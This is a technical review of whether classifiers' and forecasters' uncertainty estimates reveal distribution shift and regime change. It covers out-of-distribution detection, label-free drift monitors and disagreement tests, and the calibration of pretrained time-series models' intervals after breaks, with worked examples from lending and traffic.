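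Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar pictures, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average. A score that couldn't tell the two apart would have accepted 95% of both, so confidence does help detect unfamiliar pictures, but it missed most of them.

Measuring distances between features, rather than confidence, did not solve the problem. In a network trained on planes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs almost coincided with those of cats, and a standard distance measure had an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. Modelling how common each input is did not solve the problem either. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, flagged unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on textures.

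Li and colleagues also object to ensembles and other estimates of epistemic uncertainty. As familiar data accumulate, uncertainty about a model's parameters shrinks, which lowers the estimate everywhere, even on inputs the model has never seen. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse as the training set grew. This is a good argument against models with a fixed set of parameters, but it does not apply to the Gaussian process above, whose variance stays high far from the data however much data arrives at one spot. As in Young's construction, the estimate disappears even though the model is still ignorant about unfamiliar inputs, which is a fault in the estimate rather than in the idea of using epistemic uncertainty.

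Larger pretrained networks did better. Using softmax confidence, ResNet-50, a standard network trained only on ImageNet, accepted 77% of pictures from new categories and 66% of textures, while the largest pretrained network in the comparison accepted 56% and 48%. Li and colleagues found a sudden jump in detection among networks whose pretraining data included the collection from which the "new" categories came. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to regime changes, because a network cannot be pretrained on data from a regime that has not begun.

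Training a network to be unsure can also make it less accurate. Li and colleagues trained one to give every category equal probability on a set of unrelated pictures. It became better at detecting most kinds of new category, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures fell by more than 10%.

### Missing information or unused information

Sometimes a network's features contain no sign that an input is unfamiliar. *MOOD* (2026) examined models that predict five properties of materials. It trained a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, on each model's features. On three of the five properties, the probe's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.50, about what chance would give, and no detector that uses those features can be expected to do better. Detection worked best where the model's errors had grown most, which is somewhat reassuring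 for users who mainly care about errors.

In other cases the network's features do distinguish unfamiliar inputs, but nobody knows which features to look at until they have seen those inputs. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested 19 settings with documents, text and pictures. Probes trained with examples of the new inputs scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and detectors fitted only to familiar data did not match them. Still, a simple distance measure recognised some types of document that had been left out of training, such as memos or CVs, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. Detectors scored only 0.51 to 0.60 on a newsgroup about Apple hardware, whose posts resemble those in other computing groups.

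Similarity to the old categories explains much of this variation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, 2024) increased the change in meaning step by step, and most detection methods performed considerably better as it grew. Some also flagged large changes in appearance when the meaning stayed the same.

Mistakes in the test can also affect reported scores. Balachandran traced one AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance, to a test that counted memos as unfamiliar even though the network had trained on them. With memos removed from training, the same detector scored 0.911.

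### Should a detector look for novelty or for failure?

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that users need to know when a model will fail, and novelty matters only when it leads to failure. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) describes a recent move towards predicting failure. On this view, a network should be uncertain about a photograph with several objects, because it may well choose the wrong label. It should be more confident about a slightly blurred photograph if it still recognises the object.

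One of Li and colleagues' own results shows why the aim matters. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on new pairs of sentences from image captions. The model's confidence failed completely as a test of novelty, because it did not distinguish the new pairs from the old ones. But the task had not changed, so if the model still judged the new pairs correctly, its confidence did not need to fall.

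The reply answers the complaint about false alarms but not the one about missed alarms, because a classifier that is certain a dog is a truck has failed by either standard. For this reason, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which studies classifiers of brain-wave recordings, combines the two approaches. A separate detector screens out unfamiliar recordings, and the classifier answers on the rest only when its softmax confidence is high enough. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) also treats the two tasks as complementary.

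Screening out unfamiliar inputs can make a model useless after a lasting change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a medical classifier that declines to answer on every image from a new scanner. The classifier makes few mistakes, but it doesn't help the hospital that bought the scanner.

### Telling a new regime from ordinary hard cases

A network's average uncertainty rises most reliably when the change damages the features the network relies on, as heavy blur does, or introduces clearly different kinds of inputs. It rises much less reliably when new categories resemble the old ones or share the features that distinguish the old ones from each other. It can fall when inputs contain extreme numerical values. If the network handles the new inputs well, uncertainty may not rise, and it should not. It also cannot respond to a change that leaves the inputs the same.

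Even when uncertainty rises dependably on unfamiliar inputs, the rise is rarely large enough to identify a single one. Suppose 1% of the pictures reaching Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network come from CIFAR-100. Of 10,000 pictures, the threshold from the table would flag 495 familiar ones and about 28 unfamiliar ones, so only one in 18 or 19 flagged pictures would be unfamiliar. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar overlap in networks trained on data with some wrong labels, where most mistakes on familiar inputs had confidence scores in the same low range as unfamiliar inputs.

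Average confidence over many inputs is far more sensitive. If all the pictures switched to CIFAR-100, it would fall from 95% to 76%, which would be obvious to anyone monitoring it. Smaller changes also show up in large batches. Suppose a bank's model is 95% confident on the 90% of applications that are easy and 65% confident on the 10% that are hard, for an average of 92%. If a new kind of applicant then makes up 5% of the total, and the model is also 65% confident about them, the average falls by 1.35 points, to 90.65%. The average for a batch of 1,000 applications would normally vary by only about 0.3 points, so the fall would stand out.

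But the average would fall by the same amount if the share of ordinary hard cases rose from 10% to 14.5%. The model would still be right about 65% of the time on those cases, as its confidence implies, but it might be right only 30% of the time on the new applicants. The fall shows that the mix of inputs has changed, but not whether the model's probabilities can still be trusted. Disagreement within an ensemble might separate the two explanations, if its members give similar probabilities for the hard cases but different ones for the new applicants. The bank can check beforehand how the members behave on familiar hard cases, but not on a kind of applicant it has never seen.

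## Which changes cannot be seen without outcomes?

When new inputs look different from the old ones, a classifier's average confidence may fall before anyone knows an outcome, but a regime change can also leave the inputs unchanged. Suppose a bank's loan model correctly gives applicants an average default probability of 2%. Employers then start cutting jobs. The same kinds of people keep applying, with the same recorded facts, but 6% of them now default. The bank cannot detect this from anything the model computes until the defaults come in.

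### The argument in three lines

A model with fixed parameters computes its uncertainty u from the input x alone, so u = h(x) for some fixed function h.

1. The probability that u falls in a given range is the probability that x is one of the inputs that h maps into that range.
2. That probability depends only on p(x), the distribution of the inputs.
3. If p(x) stays the same, so does the distribution of u, however much p(y | x) has changed.

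An alarm that monitors u therefore goes off exactly as often after the change as before it. If it has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day before the change, it has the same 5% chance of going off each day afterward, and a better uncertainty estimate would not help.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this on 1.37 million loans made through Lending Club, an American online lender, between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a logistic regression classifier on the 2008 loans, then flipped the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of the later loans in each year, leaving the inputs unchanged. Four monitors tracked the model's scores, its inputs, its confidence and the entropy of its predictions, and none of their readings changed at all. Monitors that don't use outcomes cannot detect this kind of change, so the result only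 confirms that no outcomes had leaked into them, which is how Solozobov presents it.

The unaltered loans are more informative. Between 2009 and 2013, the entropy of the model's predictions rose from 0.611 to 0.765, while the default rate rose only from 13% to 16%. By 2017 the default rate had jumped to 27%, but entropy had fallen to 0.716. The inputs did change over those years, so the model's uncertainty could have risen with the default rate. Adding heavy noise to three of the inputs also lowered the 2013 entropy, from 0.765 to 0.736. A logistic regression extrapolates along a straight line, so extreme inputs can make it more confident, as they do with ReLU networks.

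### When the premises fail

Besides unchanged inputs, the proof assumes that the model is frozen and that its inputs contain no recent outcomes.

If the default rate rises but the applications look the same, retraining the model every week on new applications cannot reveal the change while their outcomes are unknown. Training a new ensemble on them doesn't help either. In both cases, the uncertainty estimates depend only on old data and new inputs, which would be the same if the default rate had not risen. Only refitting the model on outcomes from the new regime can make a difference, and those outcomes arrive late.

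The second premise fails if, for example, the inputs include the share of loans in the applicant's district that went bad last quarter. When defaults rise, this input rises too, so even a frozen model's uncertainty can change. The change lags by the time a loan takes to go bad and enter the figure. The uncertainty may also respond poorly if that share hardly varied in the old data, because the model could not learn what a high value means. Time-series forecasters violate this premise most, since their main inputs are recent outcomes.

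Many real changes also leave some trace in the inputs. People who fear for their jobs may ask for larger loans. Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021) rely on this in *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*. They acknowledge that their alarm cannot detect a change in outcomes when the inputs stay the same, but assume that such changes are rare in practice. That assumption is reasonable for an ageing sensor, whose readings drift, but less so for lending, where the change may be in something missing from the model's inputs, as it was with the subprime mortgages.

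The inputs can change without affecting the monitored score. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) proves that, for independent data, a monitor misses any shift that does not change the distribution of its score. In the paper's demonstration, the mix of a set of handwritten letters is adjusted until their scores match those of handwritten digits, and the monitor does not detect the letters.

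This blindness is not always a fault. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a huge shift that a monitor misses even though its score uses the outcomes. The input x and the outcome y are jointly normal, and the score depends on how far y lies from its expected value given x. If the mean of x moves by d and the mean of y moves by βd, where β is the slope of y on x, the prediction errors keep the same distribution. Hallberg Szabadváry calls this a fundamental limitation. But p(y | x) has not changed, so the old model predicts as well as before, and a user who only wants to know about failures would want no alarm.

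### Comparing new data with old

A two-sample test compares a batch of old data with a batch of new data and calculates how often a difference that large would arise by chance if both came from the same distribution. Such tests work poorly on raw images because images have so many pixels, so engineers first reduce each image to a few numbers. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, used the deployed model's predictions as those numbers. They assumed label shift, in which p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but its symptoms stay the same.

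Under that assumption, the bank could detect the rise in defaults from 2% to 6%. Suppose the model has a single input, whether the applicant has a late payment on file, and that 80% of future defaulters have one but only 10% of other people do. At a default rate of 2%, the share of applicants with a late payment is

0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98 = 11.4%

At a default rate of 6%, the share is 14.2%. In a batch of 1,000 applications the share normally varies by about one percentage point, so the rise would usually be noticeable. The bank could also calculate the new default rate of 6% from the 14.2% share. This requires only that late payments be more or less common among defaulters than among others. In the general case, Lipton and colleagues require an invertible confusion matrix, which is the table of how often the model predicts each class when each class is the true one. The model doesn't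 need to be accurate or calibrated.

The same applications could also result from covariate shift, in which people with a late payment still default 14% of the time and others 0.45% of the time. A rise in the share with late payments to 14.2% then implies a default rate of only 2.4%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even someone who knows the old joint distribution and the new input distribution perfectly can work out an arbitrary model's new accuracy only if some further assumption fixes p(y | x). A method that is right under label shift must therefore be wrong under covariate shift, and the bank cannot tell from the applications alone which has occurred.

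*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) examined how many cases such tests need, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The experiments altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the new pictures in various ways, with five random splits of the data and a false-alarm rate set at 5%. The best method compared the old and new distributions of each class probability from the model's softmax layer. The table shows how often it detected each change, averaged over both datasets and all three shares of altered pictures.

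| Change | 10 pictures | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rotations, shifts and zooms | 30% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Small rotations, shifts and zooms | 0% | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Heavy noise | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Slight noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Some or all pictures of one class removed | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The last row is a label shift, the kind of change the method was designed for, and detecting it reliably still took thousands of pictures. Shifts were also harder to detect when they altered a smaller share of the pictures. With 100 pictures, the test detected 64% of shifts that affected every picture but only 25% of those that affected one in ten, averaged over the kinds of change.

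With 1,000 pictures, comparing the model's probabilities detected 70% of all the simulated shifts, while comparing raw pixels detected 54%. This is encouraging for using a model's outputs as an alarm, but the test uses more than uncertainty. It responds to any change in the ten class probabilities, so it can also detect a shift that makes the model more confident or moves its predictions from one class to another.

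### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A bank would rather know how much accuracy has fallen than just that something has changed. Garg and colleagues propose a method that starts with old cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of them wrong. The engineer finds the confidence level that 10% of the old cases fall below, say 70%. If 25% of the new cases fall below 70% confidence, the method estimates the new error rate at 25%. This works only if the share of cases below the threshold still matches the error rate after the shift, but the confidence scores need not be calibrated. In tests on images and text, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

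After a pure concept shift, the share below the threshold and the estimated error rate both stay at 10%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that confidence-based estimates in general can miss this kind of shift, since the model may stay confident in predictions that have become wrong.

Real changes often fall between the extremes, and confidence then reflects part of the loss in accuracy. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) trained a classifier on 4,000 January cases from the messaging service Telegram and kept it fixed until May. If the classifier were calibrated, its error rate would equal one minus its average confidence.

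| Month | Error rate implied by confidence | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| January | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| February | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| March | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| April | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| May | 24.2% | 34.6% |

Confidence fell when errors first increased, so an alarm based on average confidence might have detected the change in February, if that average normally varies by much less than two points. But confidence was a poor measure of how much errors increased. The actual error rate rose by 21 points, while the rate implied by confidence rose by three. After March, confidence recovered slightly while errors kept rising. Confidence also understated the increase for a similar Reddit classifier trained on 2019 data. By 2023, its error rate had risen from 15.3% to 34.5%, but the rate implied by its confidence had risen only from 24.1% to 26.8%.

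Recent methods turn such estimates into decisions. *Suitability Filter* (2025) tests whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's data is within a set margin of its accuracy on the provider's test data, and returns "suitable" or "inconclusive", never "unsuitable". *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also estimates how much performance each repair to the incoming data would recover, so that engineers can start with the most valuable one.

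Other methods guard against bad estimates. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from JPMorgan's AI research group, replaces true errors with estimated ones and adjusts the alarm's threshold to control false alarms even when the estimates are imperfect. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* argues that a monitor with no outcomes can guarantee its false-alarm rate only by assuming something about the model's calibration. Its method therefore collects a few true outcomes in every round and uses them to correct the bias in the model's own guesses. These outcomes would also expose a concept shift, but a lender has to wait for them.

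### Alarms on rising uncertainty

Baier and colleagues tested uncertainty as an alarm. They measured it with dropout and fed each value into ADWIN, an algorithm that keeps a window of recent values and raises an alarm when the averages of the older and newer values clearly differ. For comparison, they ran a two-sample test on each input separately.

The experiments used two artificial data streams so that the time of each change would be known. In one, called Friedman, the outcome depends on five of ten inputs. Some changes affected the relation between inputs and outcomes, and others affected only the inputs. In the table, an alarm counts as false if it did not correspond to a change in that relation.

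| Stream | Monitor | Average delay, observations | False alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Uncertainty | 132.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Friedman | Inputs | 65.7 | 17 | 0 |
| Mixed | Uncertainty | 247.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | Inputs | 50.3 | 11 | 0 |

The uncertainty monitor took two to five times as long as the input test to raise an alarm, but it never raised a false one. An input test responds to a change in any input, including those the model ignores, whereas uncertainty moves only if the change affects the model's predictions. If a company must pay experts for new labels after each alarm, the uncertainty monitor could well be the better choice, even though it is slower.

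The test favoured the uncertainty alarm in two ways. Baier and colleagues created every change by altering the distribution of some inputs, so they never tested the alarm on a change that it cannot detect. They also set each monitor's sensitivity on data containing one change, and a bank that has never experienced a regime change has no such data.

Nobody knew when the changes happened in the ten real datasets, so Baier and colleagues judged the alarms by retraining the model at each one and measuring how well it predicted. The model predicted better on all ten than with the same number of evenly spaced retrainings, though sometimes only slightly. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (Winter, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) followed this up by testing five ways of measuring uncertainty on seven real data streams. The plain entropy of an unmodified network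 did about as well as ensembles or dropout. SWAG, which samples many plausible sets of network weights, was much better calibrated than the other methods on nearly every stream, but its alarms were hardly more useful.

Winter and colleagues also compared retraining after SWAG alarms with retraining at even intervals. Using the alarms was clearly better on three streams and worse on two, with little difference on the other two. On one of the two streams where it was worse, SWAG scored 0.445 while every other uncertainty method scored at least 0.518, so the poor result there may be specific to SWAG. Still, the advantage of waiting for an alarm is less certain than the earlier study suggested. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) inserts four kinds of artificial change into seven real streams so that the dates of those changes are known.

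### Disagreement between retrained models

Several models may fit the old data equally well but give different answers on new inputs. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses this in a test called Detectron, which trains further classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the training data while disagreeing with it as much as possible on a new batch. If they disagree more on the new batch than on a batch of old data not used in training, the training data don't determine the answers for the new cases, and the test raises an alarm.

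Detectron needs the original training data and has to train again for every batch. D3M, the detector in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoids both. During training, the network learns a probability distribution over its class scores. D3M draws many sets of predictions from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main model. It repeats this on many batches of old data, and raises an alarm if the rate for a new batch is higher than, for example, 90% of the rates for the old batches.

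The same paper compares these tests with a deep ensemble's uncertainty and with a classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones. The new data came from heart patients at other hospitals, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and tissue slides that other hospitals had stained and scanned. All three shifts made the model less accurate. The table gives detection rates for 10 and 50 new cases, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%.

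| Signal | Heart patients | New CIFAR-10 pictures | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble uncertainty | 13%, 64% | 33%, 68% | 14%, 82% |
| Model's outputs (Lipton and colleagues) | 13%, 46% | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% |
| Classifier of new against old inputs | 15%, 98% | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% |
| Detectron | 24%, 82% | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% |
| D3M | 38%, 69% | 40%, 74% | 89%, 99% |

Ensemble uncertainty did far worse than the input test on heart patients but far better on the new CIFAR-10 pictures, which are harder for the model even though they look much like the old ones. With only ten cases, ensemble uncertainty was barely better than a random alarm on two of the three datasets, while the disagreement tests already caught most of the changes in tissue slides. However, D3M's detection rate varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on 50 heart patients.

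Disagreement tests are also designed to ignore harmless changes. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then used D3M to monitor it on data from later half-years. Accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients, accuracy fell sharply and all the methods detected the change.

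What counts as harmful depends on which alternative models the test includes. If it allows every function that fits the old data, some of them will disagree about almost any new kind of input, so nearly every shift looks harmful. If it allows only simple functions, the old data may also determine the answers elsewhere, in which case the test raises no alarm. The proofs behind D3M also assume that the true relation between inputs and outcomes does not change. When the bank's applicants stay the same but more of them default, models that fit the old loans disagree no more than before.

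Disagreement can also come from a model with different training. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable one language model's answer is under a second model. This worked better than the first model's own uncertainty on tests of knowledge and mathematics, because it caught some confident mistakes. It would not catch a mistake that both models make, such as one based on a fact that both learned and that has since changed.

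### Large changes that do no harm

A monitor without outcomes can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong with the model. Rabanser and colleagues compared the official training and test sets of a handwritten-digit dataset, which are supposed to be a random split, and their test detected a shift. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a billion times, but it did not affect the classifier's performance. In another dataset, the old pictures showed objects from one side and the new pictures showed them from the other. The test detected that shift too, although accuracy was unaffected.

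Larger samples make this problem worse because they make trivial differences statistically significant. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every two-sample test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to separate new pictures from old, then checked the true labels of the pictures it ranked as most typical of the new data. If the deployed model got many of those wrong, they judged the shift harmful. They needed labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth of the sample. This is practical for pictures, which a person can label immediately, but nobody can tell from a loan application whether the borrower will default.

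An easier approach is to assume that bigger shifts do more damage. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested this assumption on road traffic with two pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, which predict new series without retraining. They used three sets of sensor readings and three shifts in each: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from most of the sensors to a group in another area. Their main measure of severity was the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average amount by which readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every reading fell by 50 vehicles, the distance would be 50. The table gives the results for San Diego.

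| Shift | Distance, vehicles per 15 minutes | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 55.1 | +29% | +8% |
| Sensors in another area | 92.6 | −26% | −26% |
| Peak to off-peak | 142.2 | −34% | −35% |

The smallest shift was the only one that made the forecasts worse. Across all nine shifts, errors stayed the same or fell in seven, and the rank correlation between severity and the change in error was −0.47 (p = 0.20). Two other measures, the difference in means and the largest gap between the cumulative distributions, gave similar results.

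The correlation's negative sign means little, because quiet roads are easier to forecast. When Bishi and colleagues measured accuracy relative to a simple historical average, the correlation was +0.02, though San Diego's weekends still showed the biggest loss of skill. Nine shifts are too few to rule out a modest positive relation, and the paper cites a study that found a correlation above 0.60 when comparing whole datasets. The results do show that ranking shifts by size can put the most damaging one last.

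Bishi and colleagues attribute this to how the forecasters rescale their inputs. Each model subtracts the average of the recent readings, divides by their standard deviation, makes a forecast and then reverses both steps. If every reading, past and future, rises by 1,000, the forecast also rises by 1,000. The error stays the same, even though the distance between the old and new readings is 1,000.

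This holds only once all the recent readings come from the new regime, so the first forecasts after a location shift still miss. Rescaling also cannot be the whole explanation, because measuring the distance on rescaled readings gave a correlation of −0.56, no better than before. All these measures ignore the order of the readings, which matters greatly in a forecast.

Bishi and colleagues conclude that when these models fail, "they fail without warning". This goes further than their evidence, because they did not check whether the models' own prediction intervals widened. They note that their results come only from traffic data and two models. Because weekends are a regular pattern, the study is about how severity relates to harm, not about lasting regime changes.

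The weekend failure nevertheless resembles the loan example. Almost all of it occurred on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error was 67% higher than on weekdays, compared with 2% higher on Sundays. The model's input covers the previous 128 hours. At eight o'clock on a Saturday morning, that input begins at the start of Monday, so it includes no earlier weekend and, apart from Saturday's first few hours, looks like the input before a working day. By Sunday it includes a whole Saturday, which is probably why the forecasts recover, although the paper does not test this. The calendar identifies weekends without relying on the readings, and a rule that used Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends reduced the average weekend error from 26.14 vehicles to 21.57.

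## Do forecasting models widen their intervals when the regime changes?

A model with fixed parameters can react to a change only if the change affects its inputs. A time-series forecaster's main inputs are recent outcomes, so its prediction intervals can widen without retraining. For example, if a shop's sales jump on Monday, the history used for Tuesday's forecast includes the jump.

If engineers set an interval once and never update it, it cannot widen when the regime changes. Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement on an announced date, and a 90% interval computed before the move covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days (Li, 2026, *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*).

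### From recent history to a distribution

A pretrained forecaster rescales a window of recent values and passes them through a network whose parameters stay fixed, producing a probability distribution for each future step. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* sorts the models by the form of this output. Lag-Llama predicts the parameters of a bell-shaped curve with fat tails. Amazon's original Chronos divides the range of values into bins and predicts a probability for each. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (Achour, Bouher and colleagues, 2025) reports that it typically uses 4,096 bins. Newer versions of Chronos and Google's TimesFM predict a set of percentiles directly. Sundial generates many possible futures, from which the user calculates the percentiles.

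TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, has about 330 million parameters and predicts nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The widest interval it offers is therefore an 80% interval, as Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) point out in *Foundation or Formula?*

Models that predict percentiles usually learn them by minimizing the pinball loss, which weights errors differently depending on whether the outcome is above or below the prediction. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 9 when the outcome is ten units above the prediction and 1 when it is ten units below. The average loss is lowest when 10% of outcomes lie above the prediction.

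This training can teach a network to react to breaks. Suppose that three-quarters of the sudden upward jumps in the training series are outliers and the rest begin lasting shifts. After such a jump, the loss is lowest when the predicted 90th percentile is near the new level and the 10th is near the old one, so the interval widens. The frequency of breaks in the training data plays the same role as the hazard rate in a Bayesian model. If a user's series breaks much more or less often than the training series did, the network will react too weakly or too strongly, respectively.

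*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) shows that transformers, the type of network behind most pretrained forecasters, can approximate the Bayesian average over possible change points. The proof covers a single change in a linear relation and does not show that any particular transformer has learned to do this. In the paper's experiments, marking in the input where the change occurred improved a pretrained forecaster's predictions for infectious diseases and financial series, so the forecaster had evidently not extracted all of that information from the history alone.

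Rescaling also widens the intervals, but in a long window it widens them as slowly as re-estimating the variance from all the data would, so any faster reaction has to come from the network.

### Good calibration on average

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares five pretrained forecasters with two models fitted to each dataset, the classical ARIMA method and a neural network called N-BEATS. The six datasets cover online reviews, shopping, blood glucose, heart rate, crime and patents. For each predicted percentile, the paper measures the gap between the percentage of outcomes that should fall below it and the percentage that do, then averages these gaps. For example, if 14% of outcomes fall below the predicted 10th percentile, the gap is four percentage points.

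The pretrained forecasters' average gap was about five points or less on every dataset except patents, where all the methods were overconfident. Both fitted models generally had larger gaps, and their intervals tended to be too wide. The pretrained forecasters were not consistently overconfident or underconfident, which Adler and colleagues attribute to training on a loss that rewards accurate percentiles. But overconfidence appeared in long-range forecasts when a model had to treat its own earlier predictions as observations.

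A five-point gap at each end of the interval can still matter. If 15% of outcomes fall below the predicted 10th percentile and 15% fall above the 90th, an 80% interval covers only 70% of outcomes.

The later and larger study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration*, tested 14 pretrained forecasters on 55 dataset configurations and had more mixed results. It also measured the gap separately for each forecast step, because intervals that are too wide for tomorrow can offset intervals that are too narrow for next week. The table gives the average gap for six of the models, in percentage points.

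| Model | All steps pooled | Average of separate steps | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 15.8 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 14.9 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 16.5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 17.1 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 19.4 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 24.1 |

Sundial's 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. Even models whose coverage was close to the stated level on average had large errors in particular conditions. When Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10th percentile. Errors in the opposite direction at low pollution levels hid this in the average.

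The researchers also tried to correct the percentiles using past errors. A correction fitted to the earliest 20% of forecasts cut the pooled gap on later ones by 37%. When they fitted it to a random 20% from the whole period instead, the reduction was 67%. A likely reason is that the models' miscalibration changed over time, which made early errors a poorer guide to later ones.

### After a break in the history

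Neither calibration study tests breaks separately, and Adler and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work. Ebrahim and colleagues tested a break directly, using simulated series that no model could have seen in training. The level of each series jumped by ten standard deviations of the noise 70% of the way through its history. TimesFM-3 and several classical methods then forecast the 12 values following the end of the history.

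The classical methods' 80% intervals covered between 97% and 99.9% of outcomes, because the jump had inflated their variance estimates. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and covered 83% to 89%, so it had adapted to the new regime much better, although its intervals were still slightly too wide.

The shortest histories had 24 observations, about seven of them from after the break, so the test measured how the models recovered rather than how they first reacted. TimesFM-3's better forecasts may be less useful to an operator who wants an alarm. The classical methods' intervals stayed too wide, which was a lasting sign of the break, while TimesFM-3's had already lost much of that excess width.

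How much history a method uses strongly affects how long a break harms its forecasts. *SynForecast* (2026) added a shift of three standard deviations to monthly series at different distances from the end. NHITS, a neural network that received only the last 18 observations, was almost unaffected by shifts before that window but made much larger errors when the shift fell inside it. AutoETS, a classical smoothing method fitted to the whole history, lost only a little accuracy when the shift came six or more observations before the end. When the shift came exactly six observations before the end, AutoETS lost far less accuracy than NHITS. These results concern point forecasts, but a pretrained forecaster's intervals also depend on how much of its window the new regime fills.

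### When traffic may flow or jam

In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained forecasters on freeway traffic speeds in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. They chose sensors where congestion was common, gave each model 14 hours of readings and computed 90% intervals for up to an hour ahead. They classified a forecast period as free flow if the speed stayed above 55 mph, as congested if it stayed below 25 mph, and as a transition otherwise.

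Coverage was close to 90% in free flow, somewhat lower in congestion and, for most models, much lower in transitions. The table shows transition coverage for forecasts an hour ahead, first with the models' own intervals and then after two corrections.

| Area and model | Own intervals | Width-only correction | Mixture correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles: Chronos-T5 | 68.2% | 71.3% | 78.3% |
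| Los Angeles: Chronos-Bolt | 68.6% | 69.7% | 78.7% |
| Los Angeles: Moirai | 80.3% | 80.9% | 84.1% |
| Bay Area: Chronos-T5 | 65.0% | 65.5% | 76.7% |
| Bay Area: Chronos-Bolt | 54.9% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| Bay Area: Moirai | 71.6% | 72.1% | 74.2% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the forecasts. Suppose that an hour from now, traffic is equally likely to be flowing at about 65 mph or crawling at about 15 mph, with a standard deviation of 3 mph in each case. A forecast with both peaks has a 90% interval from about 11 to 69 mph. The models instead produced forecasts with a single peak between the two speeds. An interval from 25 to 55 mph, for example, would miss almost every outcome.

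The mixture correction replaces some of a model's simulated outcomes with speeds that followed similar past readings at the same sensor. It replaces more when switches between flowing and congested traffic have been more common. This raised coverage by 2.6 to 16.3 percentage points. The width-only correction, adaptive conformal inference, widens later intervals after misses and raised coverage by only 0.5 to 3.1 points.

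The mixture also made the intervals 50% to 80% wider, so this comparison does not prove that shape matters more than width. A wide enough single-peaked distribution would also cover both speeds, but it would put most of its probability around 40 mph, where traffic seldom stays. The width-only correction responded to misses in all conditions, so the many successful forecasts in free flow kept it from widening the intervals much. A version that kept a separate record for transitions did little better, adding 1.3 to 2.9 points.

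Sorting the forecasts by the speeds that followed, as Wang and colleagues did, also exaggerates the failure. Suppose a road has a 4% chance of jamming. A perfectly calibrated 90% interval could run from 58 to 70 mph and miss every jam. Its coverage among the jams alone would be zero, even though the forecaster had stated the risk correctly. A fairer test would group forecasts by something known beforehand, such as the current speed and the time of day.

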